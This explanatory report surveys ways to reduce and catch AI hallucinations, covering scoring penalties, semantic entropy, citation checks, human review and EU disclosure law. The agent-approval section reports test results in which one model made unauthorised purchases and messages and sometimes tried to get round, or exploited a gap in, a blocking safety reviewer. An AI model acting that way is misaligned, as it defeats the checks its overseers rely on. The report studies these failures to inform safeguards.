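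Mainstream tests have changed less. On Artificial Analysis's list of evaluations in December 2026, AA-Omniscience is the only one whose description mentions a deduction for wrong answers. A legal benchmark on the list gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination. This removes the reward for bluffing, but a bluff still scores no worse than handing in nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues have continued to press for change, publishing *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* in *Nature* in May 2026.

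A penalty of 1 per error is also mild. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 had the best net score of its time but ranked only 15th at avoiding wrong answers when it did not know. Its successor, Fable 5.2, got about 79 of every 100 questions right and 12 wrong. With a penalty of 9 per error, it would score about −29. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a model that knew of the higher penalty might have abstained more. But an intelligence analyst might well want the 90% confidence threshold that a penalty of 9 implies, and the published ranking does not show which model would do best at that threshold.

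### Do models respond to the penalty?

The proposal assumes that a model can judge how likely it is to be right and act on that judgment. The evidence on this is mixed. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that the confidence models expressed stayed the same as the stated penalty for wrong answers rose, as it should, because a penalty does not change the odds of being right. But the models did not act on that confidence, and went on answering even when the penalty made abstaining the better choice.

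*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 27B abstained more often when its instructions set a higher confidence threshold for answering, though it gave its confidence too little weight relative to the threshold. Without a stated threshold, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 39%. At that confidence, about three in five of a well-calibrated model's answers are wrong.

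Developers can also penalise wrong answers in training. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's answers and adjusts the model towards those that scored well. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two systems that use such penalties. TruthRL uses a penalty of 1, while Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty, since a fixed penalty teaches only one confidence threshold. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains a model to rank its confidence across many questions, so that users can choose how much risk to accept.

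Too high a penalty for wrong answers can make a model stop answering almost entirely. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics problems, of which it could initially solve 70%. At that accuracy, answering everything loses points once the penalty exceeds 2.34. With a penalty four times as high, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to at least 99% of new problems, including all those it had previously solved eight times out of eight. Training had raised its accuracy to between 77% and 80%, but it would have needed 90% to break even by answering everything at that penalty. With a penalty only a quarter above 2.34, it still answered 94% of new problems.

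It may be easier to leave the model alone and train a separate program to decide which answers to release. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on a 14-billion-parameter model. They used Kalai and colleagues' scoring with every number multiplied by 1 − *t*. As their simplest control, they asked the original model whether its answer was true, adjusted the resulting probability and withheld answers below the threshold. The separate program did much better on trivia questions.

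| Per 1,000 trivia questions | Original model's confidence | Trained selector |
|---|---|---|
| Answers released | 202 | 309 |
| Right | about 156 | about 264 |
| Wrong | about 46 | about 45 |

The selector released about 70% more right answers without adding errors. Retraining the model itself did not consistently improve results, though each run used only 504 questions and one computer, so a large company might do better. On a second set of questions, taken from Google searches, the selector still scored lower than a system that always abstained.

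### Detecting guesses by semantic entropy

A model that is guessing tends to guess differently each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford published a way of using this in *Nature*, which they called semantic entropy. The software puts the same question to a model several times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. It groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one, usually by testing whether each answer implies the other. It then measures how widely the answers are spread:

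entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is the share of the answers in each group. If ten answers split 5, 3 and 2, the result is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give 2.30. Ten answers that agree give 0, even if all ten are wrong.

The method needs no reference source, so it can flag doubtful answers to questions that nobody has researched. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the method catches only some hallucinations, the arbitrary ones that Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it also takes a lot of computation, because it always requires several answers. Generating ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one. A successor that needs less computation,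 the semantic entropy probe, is a small classifier that estimates the entropy from the model's internal numbers.

Repeated errors remain a serious weakness. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, generated 15 extra answers to each question and separated the wrong answers that stayed the same every time from those that varied. They scored each detector by how often it rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. These are the results for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, on science questions:

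| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier reading the model's internal numbers | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal numbers | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts but about as many that repeated, so semantic entropy can probably catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. Adding a second model helps because different models rarely repeat the same error. When one model consistently answered a question wrongly, a larger model from another company consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) computes semantic entropy from the pooled answers of several models. Pooling would not have exposed bixonimania, though, because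 several companies' chatbots had picked up the same fake studies.

Long answers cause a different problem, because one false claim easily leads to another. Once a model has invented a scientist, it can go on to describe her laboratory with little sign of uncertainty. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that semantic entropy, a measure of a model's uncertainty, was 28–34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first in a run. These later claims were also nearly four times as common as the first ones. The tests used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the figures may not hold for leading models.

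Rewording the question catches some errors that repetition misses. But *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that errors which survive rewording are also the hardest to detect and correct by other methods. (Confusingly, it calls these "confabulation", the word Farquhar and colleagues use for errors that change from one attempt to the next.)

Anyone can try a crude version of semantic entropy by asking a chatbot the same question again in a new chat. If the intelligence manager in Birmingham had done this and Copilot had named a different opponent, that would have been a clear warning, though getting West Ham again would have proved very little.

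### Grounding and citations

Basing an answer on retrieved web pages lets a chatbot use facts it didn't learn in training and gives readers links to check. Particle News reports that web browsing reduced hallucinations in long answers from OpenAI's models and cut fake citations. It also reports that about 39% of citations were wrong in one evaluation without browsing.

A citation can link to a real page that does not support the claim it is attached to. In 2023 Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people compare the answers of four AI search engines with the pages they cited. Only about half of the sentences were fully supported by their citations, and about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they were attached to. Those products are long out of date, but Kevin Wu, James Zou and colleagues published similar results for medical questions in 2025. With web search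 on, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements had no support in the sources it cited. Neither study measured whether the statements were true, so some of the unsupported ones were probably correct.

Search also leaves models with an incentive to guess, because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, ordinary marking still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful. The West Midlands football officer's search of police records found nothing on a Maccabi match, and a chatbot in that position ought to report the empty result. OpenAI tests something similar by giving a model a task that requires search while the search tool is broken. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the broken tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did, so training can evidently improve this behaviour.

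Citations seem to help readers. In an experiment published in 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on a chatbot's wrong answers when the answers came with sources. The benefit depends on people using the sources, but most ChatGPT users say they don't click on them.

### Checking each claim automatically

Software can check an answer's linked sources for the reader. A claim checker splits the answer into individual statements, finds the passage that should support each one, and judges whether the passage supports it, contradicts it or does neither. The product can then delete or mark the statements that fail.

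Judging whether the passage supports the statement is the difficult step. The method that needs the least computation turns both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how close they are. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) reports that this method separated true from false perfectly on one set of artificial hallucinations, but on another set, written by ChatGPT, it flagged every correct answer along with the false ones. Most of the false statements in the second set were subtle rewordings or inferences that stayed close to the source. "The court issued a warrant for his arrest" and "The court issued a warrant after his arrest" differ by one word, so a measure of similarity barely separates them. According to the paper, the method will get worse as models write more plausibly.

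A language model can judge such differences better, but *HalluScan* (2026) notes that a judge model can also hallucinate and adds considerable cost. Alansari and Luqman (2025) surveyed the field in *Large Language Models Hallucination* and concluded that no single method works in all circumstances. Checks against retrieved documents depend on their quality, and checks based on confidence fail when a model is confidently wrong. They recommend combining methods with different weaknesses.

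Chakrabarti went further and used a stronger model to guide a weaker one as it wrote. Where the two diverged sharply, the software steered the weaker model away from words they disagreed on unusually strongly. This removed 35–74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer. The result is impressive as research, but a company that can afford to run the stronger model all the time could have it write the answer instead.

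Simple checks can still catch serious errors. A text search would have shown that two of the pages Google cited for the supposed lawsuit against Wolf River Electric did not mention the company. Because an accusation against a named person or company can do so much damage, a developer could reasonably require that at least one cited page contain the same accusation against that person or company. This rule would not catch a false accusation that a website had already published.

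### Expressing doubt and displaying warnings

Developers can design systems to express uncertainty in their answers. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 404 people who answered medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more of the questions right. An impersonal phrase, "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. The first-person wording reduced people's reliance on wrong answers but did not eliminate it.

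Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that, without such signals, people overestimated how often a model's answers were right. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's own confidence, people's estimates became more realistic. This works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, so wording that expresses doubt will miss the same repeated errors that semantic entropy misses.

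A fixed notice such as "AI responses may include mistakes" is easy to add, but it appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it can't help readers decide which ones to check. Labelling only the doubtful answers would be more useful, but it could make people trust unlabelled errors more. In experiments with news headlines, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe false headlines that had no warning.

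Labels also tend to disappear when someone copies an answer. Doubt expressed within the sentence is more likely to be copied along with the claim. "I found no record of a match, but it may have been against West Ham" would have looked odd in a police plan, and somebody might have asked about it. Rewriting an answer into an official format, as the analyst did in the ship case, can still remove such phrases.

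Stating confidence as a number is awkward in conversation. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a chatbot reporting that it is 1/365 certain of a birthday. Leaving out the detail is often better, and they suggest "Sometime in autumn" in place of an invented date. They concede that grading every answer as right, wrong or "I don't know" doesn't properly credit these less specific answers.

### Withholding answers on news and private people

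A company may prefer that its product not answer at all on some risky subjects. Apple withdrew its news summaries for six months. Google said in May 2024 that it aimed not to show AI Overviews for hard news. In the same year, it stopped Gemini from answering many questions about elections.

Waiting to answer makes sense for breaking news, because early reports are often wrong and corrections take time. Full Fact's tests support this, since chatbots made far fewer major errors after the charity published its fact checks. But the industry as a whole has moved away from waiting, and the chatbots in NewsGuard's tests had stopped declining questions by August 2025.

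Questions about news are also hard to recognise. Three assistants in the broadcasters' study answered "Who is the pope?" incorrectly after Francis died, and that question doesn't look like one about news. A filter that looks for words such as "attack" or "breaking" would have missed it. It would be safer for an assistant to check the dates of the pages it retrieves and decline to answer when recent ones disagree.

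Private people need a different test, because a model can't look up who is private. The software researcher Martin Monperrus asked many models about himself. Some made no false statements, but GPT-5.1 made two. One Chinese model answered that there was no widely recognised figure of that name. Monperrus accepts this as correct, but points out that the model gave no information, which is a different kind of failure.

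Blocking a name, as OpenAI did for the Australian mayor Brian Hood, protects only people who have already complained. Arve Hjalmar Holmen could not have asked for a block before he knew that ChatGPT had falsely called him a murderer. He would have been protected by a general rule that chatbots make no statement about a person's crimes, health or family unless it appears on a page they have retrieved. Users would lose little under this rule, since a chatbot's statements on these subjects are unreliable without such a page.

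### Approval before an agent acts

A false statement in an agent's output can reach a third party before the user has read it. The obvious safeguard is to make the agent ask the user first. OpenAI instructs its agents to get the user's approval before some actions, such as making a purchase or sending certain messages. It tested this confirmation policy in simulated workplaces, with ambiguous instructions that made mistakes likely.

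| Unauthorised action | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, messages to outsiders | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy prevented four-fifths of Sol's unauthorised transactions but only about a third of its unauthorised messages. This may be because a purchase is easy to recognise, while sending a message is often part of the job. Astra sent far fewer unauthorised messages than Sol even without the policy, so better training reduced them more than the instructions did. The tests measured whether the agent had permission, not whether its messages were true.

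An instruction works only if the model follows it. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a firmer safeguard called Auto-review, in which a second model reviews risky commands and blocks any it considers unsafe. When a command was blocked, Sol at its highest effort setting tried to get around the block in 5% of test runs, mostly by attempting something very similar. In 0.3% it exploited a gap in a badly configured review system. Astra never tried to get around a block in the tests.

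Developers also have to decide what an agent should do when the user doesn't reply. In Codex, Astra can ask a question and continue work that doesn't depend on the answer. If no reply comes, it proceeds on sensible assumptions "where appropriate" and otherwise waits, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Proceeding on an assumption seems reasonable when choosing a file format, but an agent should never treat silence as permission to send a form to the police.

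A good approval screen would show the recipient and the exact text. Anyone who had read "I may have information regarding this case" on such a screen would have known that there was no witness, and the Philadelphia tip would have been stopped. Nobody was watching each page in Anthropic's automated test, so the equivalent there is to hold back every submission. If an agent asks for approval too often, people will start approving without reading, which is a good reason to ask only about actions that affect outsiders. Approval does not help when the user believes the false claim, and many of the people who sent invented flaws to curl would presumably have approved their reports.

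### Does abstention make products useless?

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in 2025 that people would quickly abandon ChatGPT if it answered "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions. Research gives this objection some support. Caution by itself is easy to produce, even in a tiny model. Artificial Analysis found that MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience in September 2026, at 1%. But cautious systems can leave many questions unanswered. Even the better of the two that Terven and colleagues compared withheld more than two-thirds of its answers to trivia questions. If only one company adopted such a threshold for withholding answers, it might lose customers to rivals whose models answer more often.

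Most of the answers a cautious model withholds would have been wrong. In OpenAI's comparison, the GPT-5 model declined about half the questions that o4-mini attempted. Per 100 questions, it gave 49 fewer wrong answers and only two fewer right ones. A user who is told "I don't know" loses little if the alternative was a false answer, and can look elsewhere.

Kalai and colleagues' proposal also allows different thresholds for different uses. Someone who wants ideas for a novel can set the threshold at zero, while a police force can set it at 90%. This answers the objection better than a single cautious model would, but only if models learn to follow the threshold, and so far they do so unevenly. Better models also reduce the conflict. On a harder version of the test, Fable 5.2 got more questions right in December than GPT-5.5 had in April, and about a third as many wrong.

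The objection is also based only on the convenience of the person asking. A homeowner who asks about a solar installer loses a few minutes if the search engine declines to answer, but Wolf River lost contracts because Google's search engine did answer. Users have little reason to choose a more cautious product to protect strangers, so competition for users will not by itself lead companies to set the threshold high enough.

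## Checks inside organisations and duties under the law

Competition gives AI companies little reason to make their chatbots more cautious, so organisations mostly rely on their own staff to catch false statements, usually by requiring a person to check the output. *Ask ChatGPT* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) gives a typical version of this rule, under which users remain fully responsible for the final text and should cross-check it, especially on medical, legal or safety matters.

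*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans, many of whom reported checking a model's answers, for example against other online sources. These findings rely on self-reports, and experiments have produced less favourable results.

### How well people catch a model's errors

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. An error rate of 12 in 40 is high for a medical product, but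 a more accurate product's errors might be harder to notice because users would have less reason to distrust it.

People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave six cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Half of the doctors could consult ChatGPT's advice with errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the cases. These doctors scored about 14 percentage points lower than those who could consult the unaltered advice.

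The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed a model's suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

A false answer is also more convincing when it comes with reasons. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this on about 1,200 Americans in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024, published at a conference in 2025). Each person rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then change the rating. About half of the feedback was wrong. Some people saw only a label such as "This is TRUE", while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3.

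| Effect of wrong feedback on belief, in points | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further change when an explanation came with it | +0.32 | −0.72 |

These figures come from the 589 people who rated news headlines. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3's explanation added that a nationwide bus tour would stop in Raleigh. Similar detail made ChatGPT's false answer about the Glasgow fire video look well researched.

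People who did well on a test of careful thinking were no better protected against the false explanations. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's subject were slightly more likely to believe a false headline when it came with a false explanation. Explanations that did not logically support their conclusion persuaded people less. The researchers asked GPT-3 for false explanations and kept the best ones, so the figures probably overstate the effect of a typical GPT-3 error, though current models write far better than GPT-3 did.

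A correction can undo the effect of a false claim if it reaches the people who read the claim. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a model that argued for or against it. The model could persuade people in either direction, but later corrections reversed the effect of its arguments for the conspiracy. An organisation that finds a false statement in a document should therefore tell everyone who received it, as well as correcting the file.

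*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed the experiments and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. For example, medical students who saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took ChatGPT's advice on diagnoses as often as students who did not. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising. The review also points out that most studies measure whether people relied on an answer, and few record whether they tried to check it.

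Some studies are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. The four that found none all tested experts on tasks from their own work, whereas five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of a medical model's responses. Cardiologists who supervised the model usually caught its hallucinations, and together they made fewer errors overall. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no sign that doctors copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes.

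A likely reason for the difference is that a cardiologist can compare the model's claim with the patient's scan. The commanders in Birmingham had only a sentence about a football match, and checking it meant looking for evidence themselves.

### What a review lets through

Suppose, for illustration, that an organisation's staff use 2,000 statements from a chatbot in a year, and 1% of them, or 20, are false. If reviewers catch 80% of the false statements, 4 remain, and these now look more trustworthy because somebody has approved them.

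| Review | False statements that pass, on average |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| One check that catches 80% | 4 |
| One check that catches 80% of the first half and 50% of the second | 7 |
| Two independent checks that each catch 80% | 0.8 |
| Two checks, when a shared source repeats 3 of the 4 errors the first one missed | 3.2 |

In the third row, the reviewers tire. Each half of the work contains ten false statements, so 2 pass in the first half and 5 in the second. How much reviewers tire in practice is uncertain. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026) found that people became worse at spotting fake news as a session went on, but not much worse at telling whether a machine had written the text. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) also found no clear fatigue among judges looking for signs of AI writing. Judging whether a text is true may be more tiring than judging its style.

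The last two rows both have a second reviewer. If the second check is independent, it catches 80% of the 4 remaining errors. But if the first reviewer missed three of them because a web page repeated the false claim, and the second reviewer consults the same page, those three will pass again and the second check can catch only the fourth. People in Kelley and colleagues' survey who compare a chatbot's answer with other online sources face this risk, because the chatbot may have used those sources itself.

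A model is a cheap second reviewer, but it may add little. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted errors in research manuscripts, such as a number in the abstract that contradicted the results. Two older open models found 12% of the errors, or 22% when told to verify the text. A second check that caught 22% would reduce the 4 remaining errors in the example to about 3. Current models would probably do better, but any reviewer needs outside evidence to catch a false statement that is consistent with the rest of the text.

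### Practices that catch a claim or keep it traceable

The person who takes a statement from a chatbot is in the best position to check it, because nobody else has relied on it yet. If the answer cites sources, that person should open each one and read the passage that is meant to support the claim. The check also has to be the last step. Deloitte's staff used software to complete their citations after finishing their review, so an earlier check would have missed the errors the software introduced.

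An unconfirmed statement should carry a mark of its origin, such as "Copilot answer, 5 September, not checked". The mark has to stay beside the statement when someone copies or reformats the text. Police in England and Wales already have a suitable system. Guidance from the College of Policing, their professional body, tells officers to grade each piece of intelligence by whether the source is reliable and how the source knows the information. A chatbot would count as an untested source, and the basis for its information would be unclear. A commander who saw such a grade beside the West Ham match might well have asked for the match to be checked against a fixture list.

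It is better to mark individual facts that came from a model than to label every document that AI has touched. So many people now use AI to correct grammar or shorten paragraphs that readers would soon ignore the label. Organisations can remove the mark from each fact once someone has confirmed it elsewhere.

An organisation should require a second, independent source before a serious action such as a ban, an arrest or a boarding. Two sources are independent if an error in one would not have been copied into the other. Either club's records could have been the second source for the match. Under such a rule, somebody would also have had to explain why the match was missing from police records.

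A second source is not always available, especially in intelligence work, and waiting for one can be dangerous. A commander may then have to act on a single source, but should know that there is only one.

Keeping a log of prompts and answers makes errors much easier to trace, though it does not prevent them. A log of the Copilot search might have kept the chief constable of West Midlands Police from giving Parliament two wrong explanations. Somebody also has to read the logs. Anthropic had a complete record of the false murder tip for 72 days before noticing it. Logs can contain confidential material, so organisations need to limit who sees them and how long they are kept.

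Finally, a document should name the person responsible for it. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), for example, includes a checklist on which the authors had to state whether a person had reviewed each output and who that person was. They answered that Claude had helped with their code and manuscript, and that they had reviewed all of it and took full responsibility. Readers have to trust that the review took place, but they know whom to ask about it. Naming someone does little if that person lacks the time or knowledge to check the document.

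Official and professional guidance mostly recommends the same things in more general terms. The UK government's *AI Playbook* of 2025 tells civil servants to keep meaningful human control at the right stages. In 2023 the National Police Chiefs' Council adopted a covenant that commits British forces to using AI transparently and accountably, but it did not prevent the Copilot search in Birmingham two years later. No published study seems to have tested whether organisations that follow such guidance make fewer errors. The Delaware law firm whose lawyer misstated real rulings had both a policy and staff training. One failure is weak evidence against training, since nobody knows how many errors the training prevented, but it shows that people do not always check even when their firm has a policy.

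### When checking takes longer than the work

The main objection to these practices is that they use up the time AI saves. In the illustrative organisation, checking each of the 2,000 statements for three minutes would take 100 hours. If the chatbot had saved 80 hours of research, the staff would have been better off without it.

The usual reply is to match the checks to the stakes. A check is worth making if it costs less than the damage it can be expected to prevent:

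cost of check < chance of error × chance of catching it × damage if it passes

Suppose a three-minute check costs £2 in staff time, each statement has a 1% chance of being wrong and reviewers catch 80% of errors. Checking then saves money when an undetected error would cost more than £2 ÷ (0.01 × 0.8), or £250. A ban on a club's supporters that rests on a false claim costs far more than this, while a wrong date in an internal newsletter costs less. If only 100 of the 2,000 statements support a serious decision, staff could spend 15 minutes on each of those and three minutes on each of a random tenth of the rest. This would take about 35 hours, compared with 100 hours for a three-minute check of every statement.

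Formal Opinion 512, the American Bar Association's 2024 guidance on generative AI, advises lawyers that the amount of checking they need to do depends on the tool and the task. This is sensible, but it also gives a busy lawyer an excuse to decide that a task needs little checking.

A more serious weakness is that the stakes can change after the check. On 5 September, the date of Maccabi's last visit was a minor detail in a plan to admit its fans. By late October it was in a report defending a ban to a national audience. Nobody had reason to spend 15 minutes checking it in September, and by October nothing showed that it still needed checking. Matching checks to stakes therefore works only if unconfirmed statements stay marked, so that the next person to use them can decide again whether to check them.

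If a task mostly involves high-stakes facts that are slow to confirm, a chatbot may save no time, and the organisation should not use one for it.

### The EU's transparency and literacy rules

The European Union has gone further than most governments in turning some of these practices into law. Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that supply chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Suppliers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave suppliers of systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply with this marking duty.

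Under a third duty, organisations that use AI must disclose that AI generated or altered a text if they publish it to inform people about a matter of public interest, such as politics, public health or policing. They need not do so if a person has reviewed the text and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50 require that review to be done by someone who knows the subject, who must examine the substance and at least check the facts. Spell-checking, automated review or a cursory approval does not count. The exception no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after the review, so it would not cover an article that a chatbot rewrites after an editor has approved it. The publisher must also make it easy to find the name or function of whoever holds editorial responsibility, along with contact details.

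South Africa's draft AI policy shows how the rule could work, although EU law did not apply to it. The cabinet had approved the draft, but nobody had checked the bibliography. Under the Commission's standard, that approval would probably not have counted as review, so the government would have had to label the parts that ChatGPT had written or altered. A label on the list of references might have led someone to check it before publication.

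Most of the errors in police and military documents would fall outside the rule even if they had happened in the EU. Internal texts do not count as published under the guidelines, so the rule would not cover a police plan or a report to a small advisory group. The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes. A news summary that a chatbot writes for one user is also outside the rule, though the other duties may apply. The guidelines even exempt an unreviewed AI-written police warning on social media about a terrorist threat, if the law authorises the use, although a false warning could cause panic within minutes.

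The rule also concerns text that AI has written or altered, which leaves a gap when a person puts a chatbot's claim into their own words. A commander who writes "Maccabi last played here in 2023" after reading a Copilot answer has arguably produced a human-written text containing a false claim. Software-readable marks are unlikely to help, because they are lost when someone retypes a claim.

Article 50 regulates disclosure of a text's origin, not its truth. A newspaper can publish a false AI-written article and still meet this duty if it labels the article, or if it omits the label after a serious review that missed the error. The rule still gives publishers a useful choice between checking a text and admitting that a machine wrote it. Some may claim a review that never took place, and a regulator would then have to ask for records.

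Organisations that break Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. The Commission approved a draft of its guidelines on these duties on 20 July and said in a covering note (European Commission, 2026) that the text would apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages. Its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, now describes the guidelines as adopted and offers the translations. They are the Commission's interpretation, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the law differently. A voluntary code of practice with practical steps for labelling came out in June, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*.

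The July amendment also weakened the duty on AI literacy. Article 4 had required organisations to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Since 27 July 2026, they have only had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and under the new text they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers argued that the old duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small companies in particular.

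The change probably matters less than it seems. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training, more than most office workers are likely to get, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. A short course that teaches people to open cited sources and keep unconfirmed facts marked would comply with the new article, but a slide show about how chatbots work may well comply too.

### Disclosure by public bodies elsewhere

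California has one of the most specific rules. Since January 2026, its police agencies have had to disclose when an officer used AI to write all or part of an official report. The officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct, and the agency must keep the AI's first draft and a record of who used the tool. Like the EU's rule, California's is aimed at AI-written text, so it may not cover a fact that an officer looked up with a chatbot.

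Other governments ask public bodies to describe their systems rather than mark their documents. In the UK, central government departments must publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly. The requirement does not bind local police forces, and a register of approved tools would not have included an employee's unauthorised use of Copilot. Australian federal agencies must publish a statement on how they use AI and name an official who is accountable for it. A reader of Deloitte's report could have learned the department's general approach to AI from such a statement, but not who had written the footnotes.

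Courts and regulators also enforce older rules that do not mention AI, including lawyers' duty to verify what they file, defamation law and the accuracy principle in data protection. These rules apply to false statements whether or not they carry a label.

### Why incident databases cannot give a rate

All these measures would be easier to judge if someone knew how often false statements from models cause harm. The two most obvious sources, both public collections, can't be used to work this out.

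The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies AI incidents from news reports. Software also writes the summaries. *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* states that West Midlands Police used Copilot "to draft a report" whose false information led to the ban. But the official findings describe searches, not drafting, and the Safety Advisory Group decided on the ban a week before it received the report with the invented match. The entry is misleading even though its summary is labelled "AI generated" and a notice says the entry does not represent the OECD's official views.

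The monitor can also count allegations as incidents. The OECD's *Police Officer Investigated for AI-Fabricated Evidence in Criminal Cases* concerns an officer in Derbyshire, England, who is suspected of using AI to create evidence. The entry describes the investigation as being at an early stage but already classifies the case as an incident with realised harm. If the allegation is true, the case may involve deliberate deception rather than hallucination, and a simple count of incidents would not distinguish between them.

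The AI Incident Database relies more on people. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports about the same event into one numbered incident. Incident 1499, *Claude Console Reportedly Generated Phantom Legal Quotations in Trump Layoffs Court Filing*, combines a Reuters story with the lawyer's apology to the court. The editors write "reportedly" and "alleged" where the facts depend on others' accounts. Similar cases can go under an existing incident as "variants", which need no outside coverage. This keeps the database readable, but the incident count doesn't show how many events occurred.

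Neither collection can be used to calculate a rate of harmful errors, because neither records how many times people used a model. Their error counts are also incomplete, since somebody has to discover an error, connect it to AI and find it worth reporting.

Counts of reported incidents can be misleading. Suppose people write 1 million documents with chatbots in one year, 1,000 of them contain a serious false statement, and the press reports 20 of those. The next year people write 4 million documents, 2,000 contain a serious false statement, and the press reports 60. The number of reported incidents has tripled, but the error rate has halved, from 0.1% to 0.05%.

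The collections are still useful for learning what kinds of error occur and how they spread. A police force that had read about *Mata v. Avianca* would have known that chatbots invent convincing details. Estimating how often errors occur requires choosing documents without knowing whether they contain any, then checking them all. Zhao and colleagues came close to this when they audited references in research papers. A police force could start by checking every factual claim in a hundred of its own reports, chosen at random.
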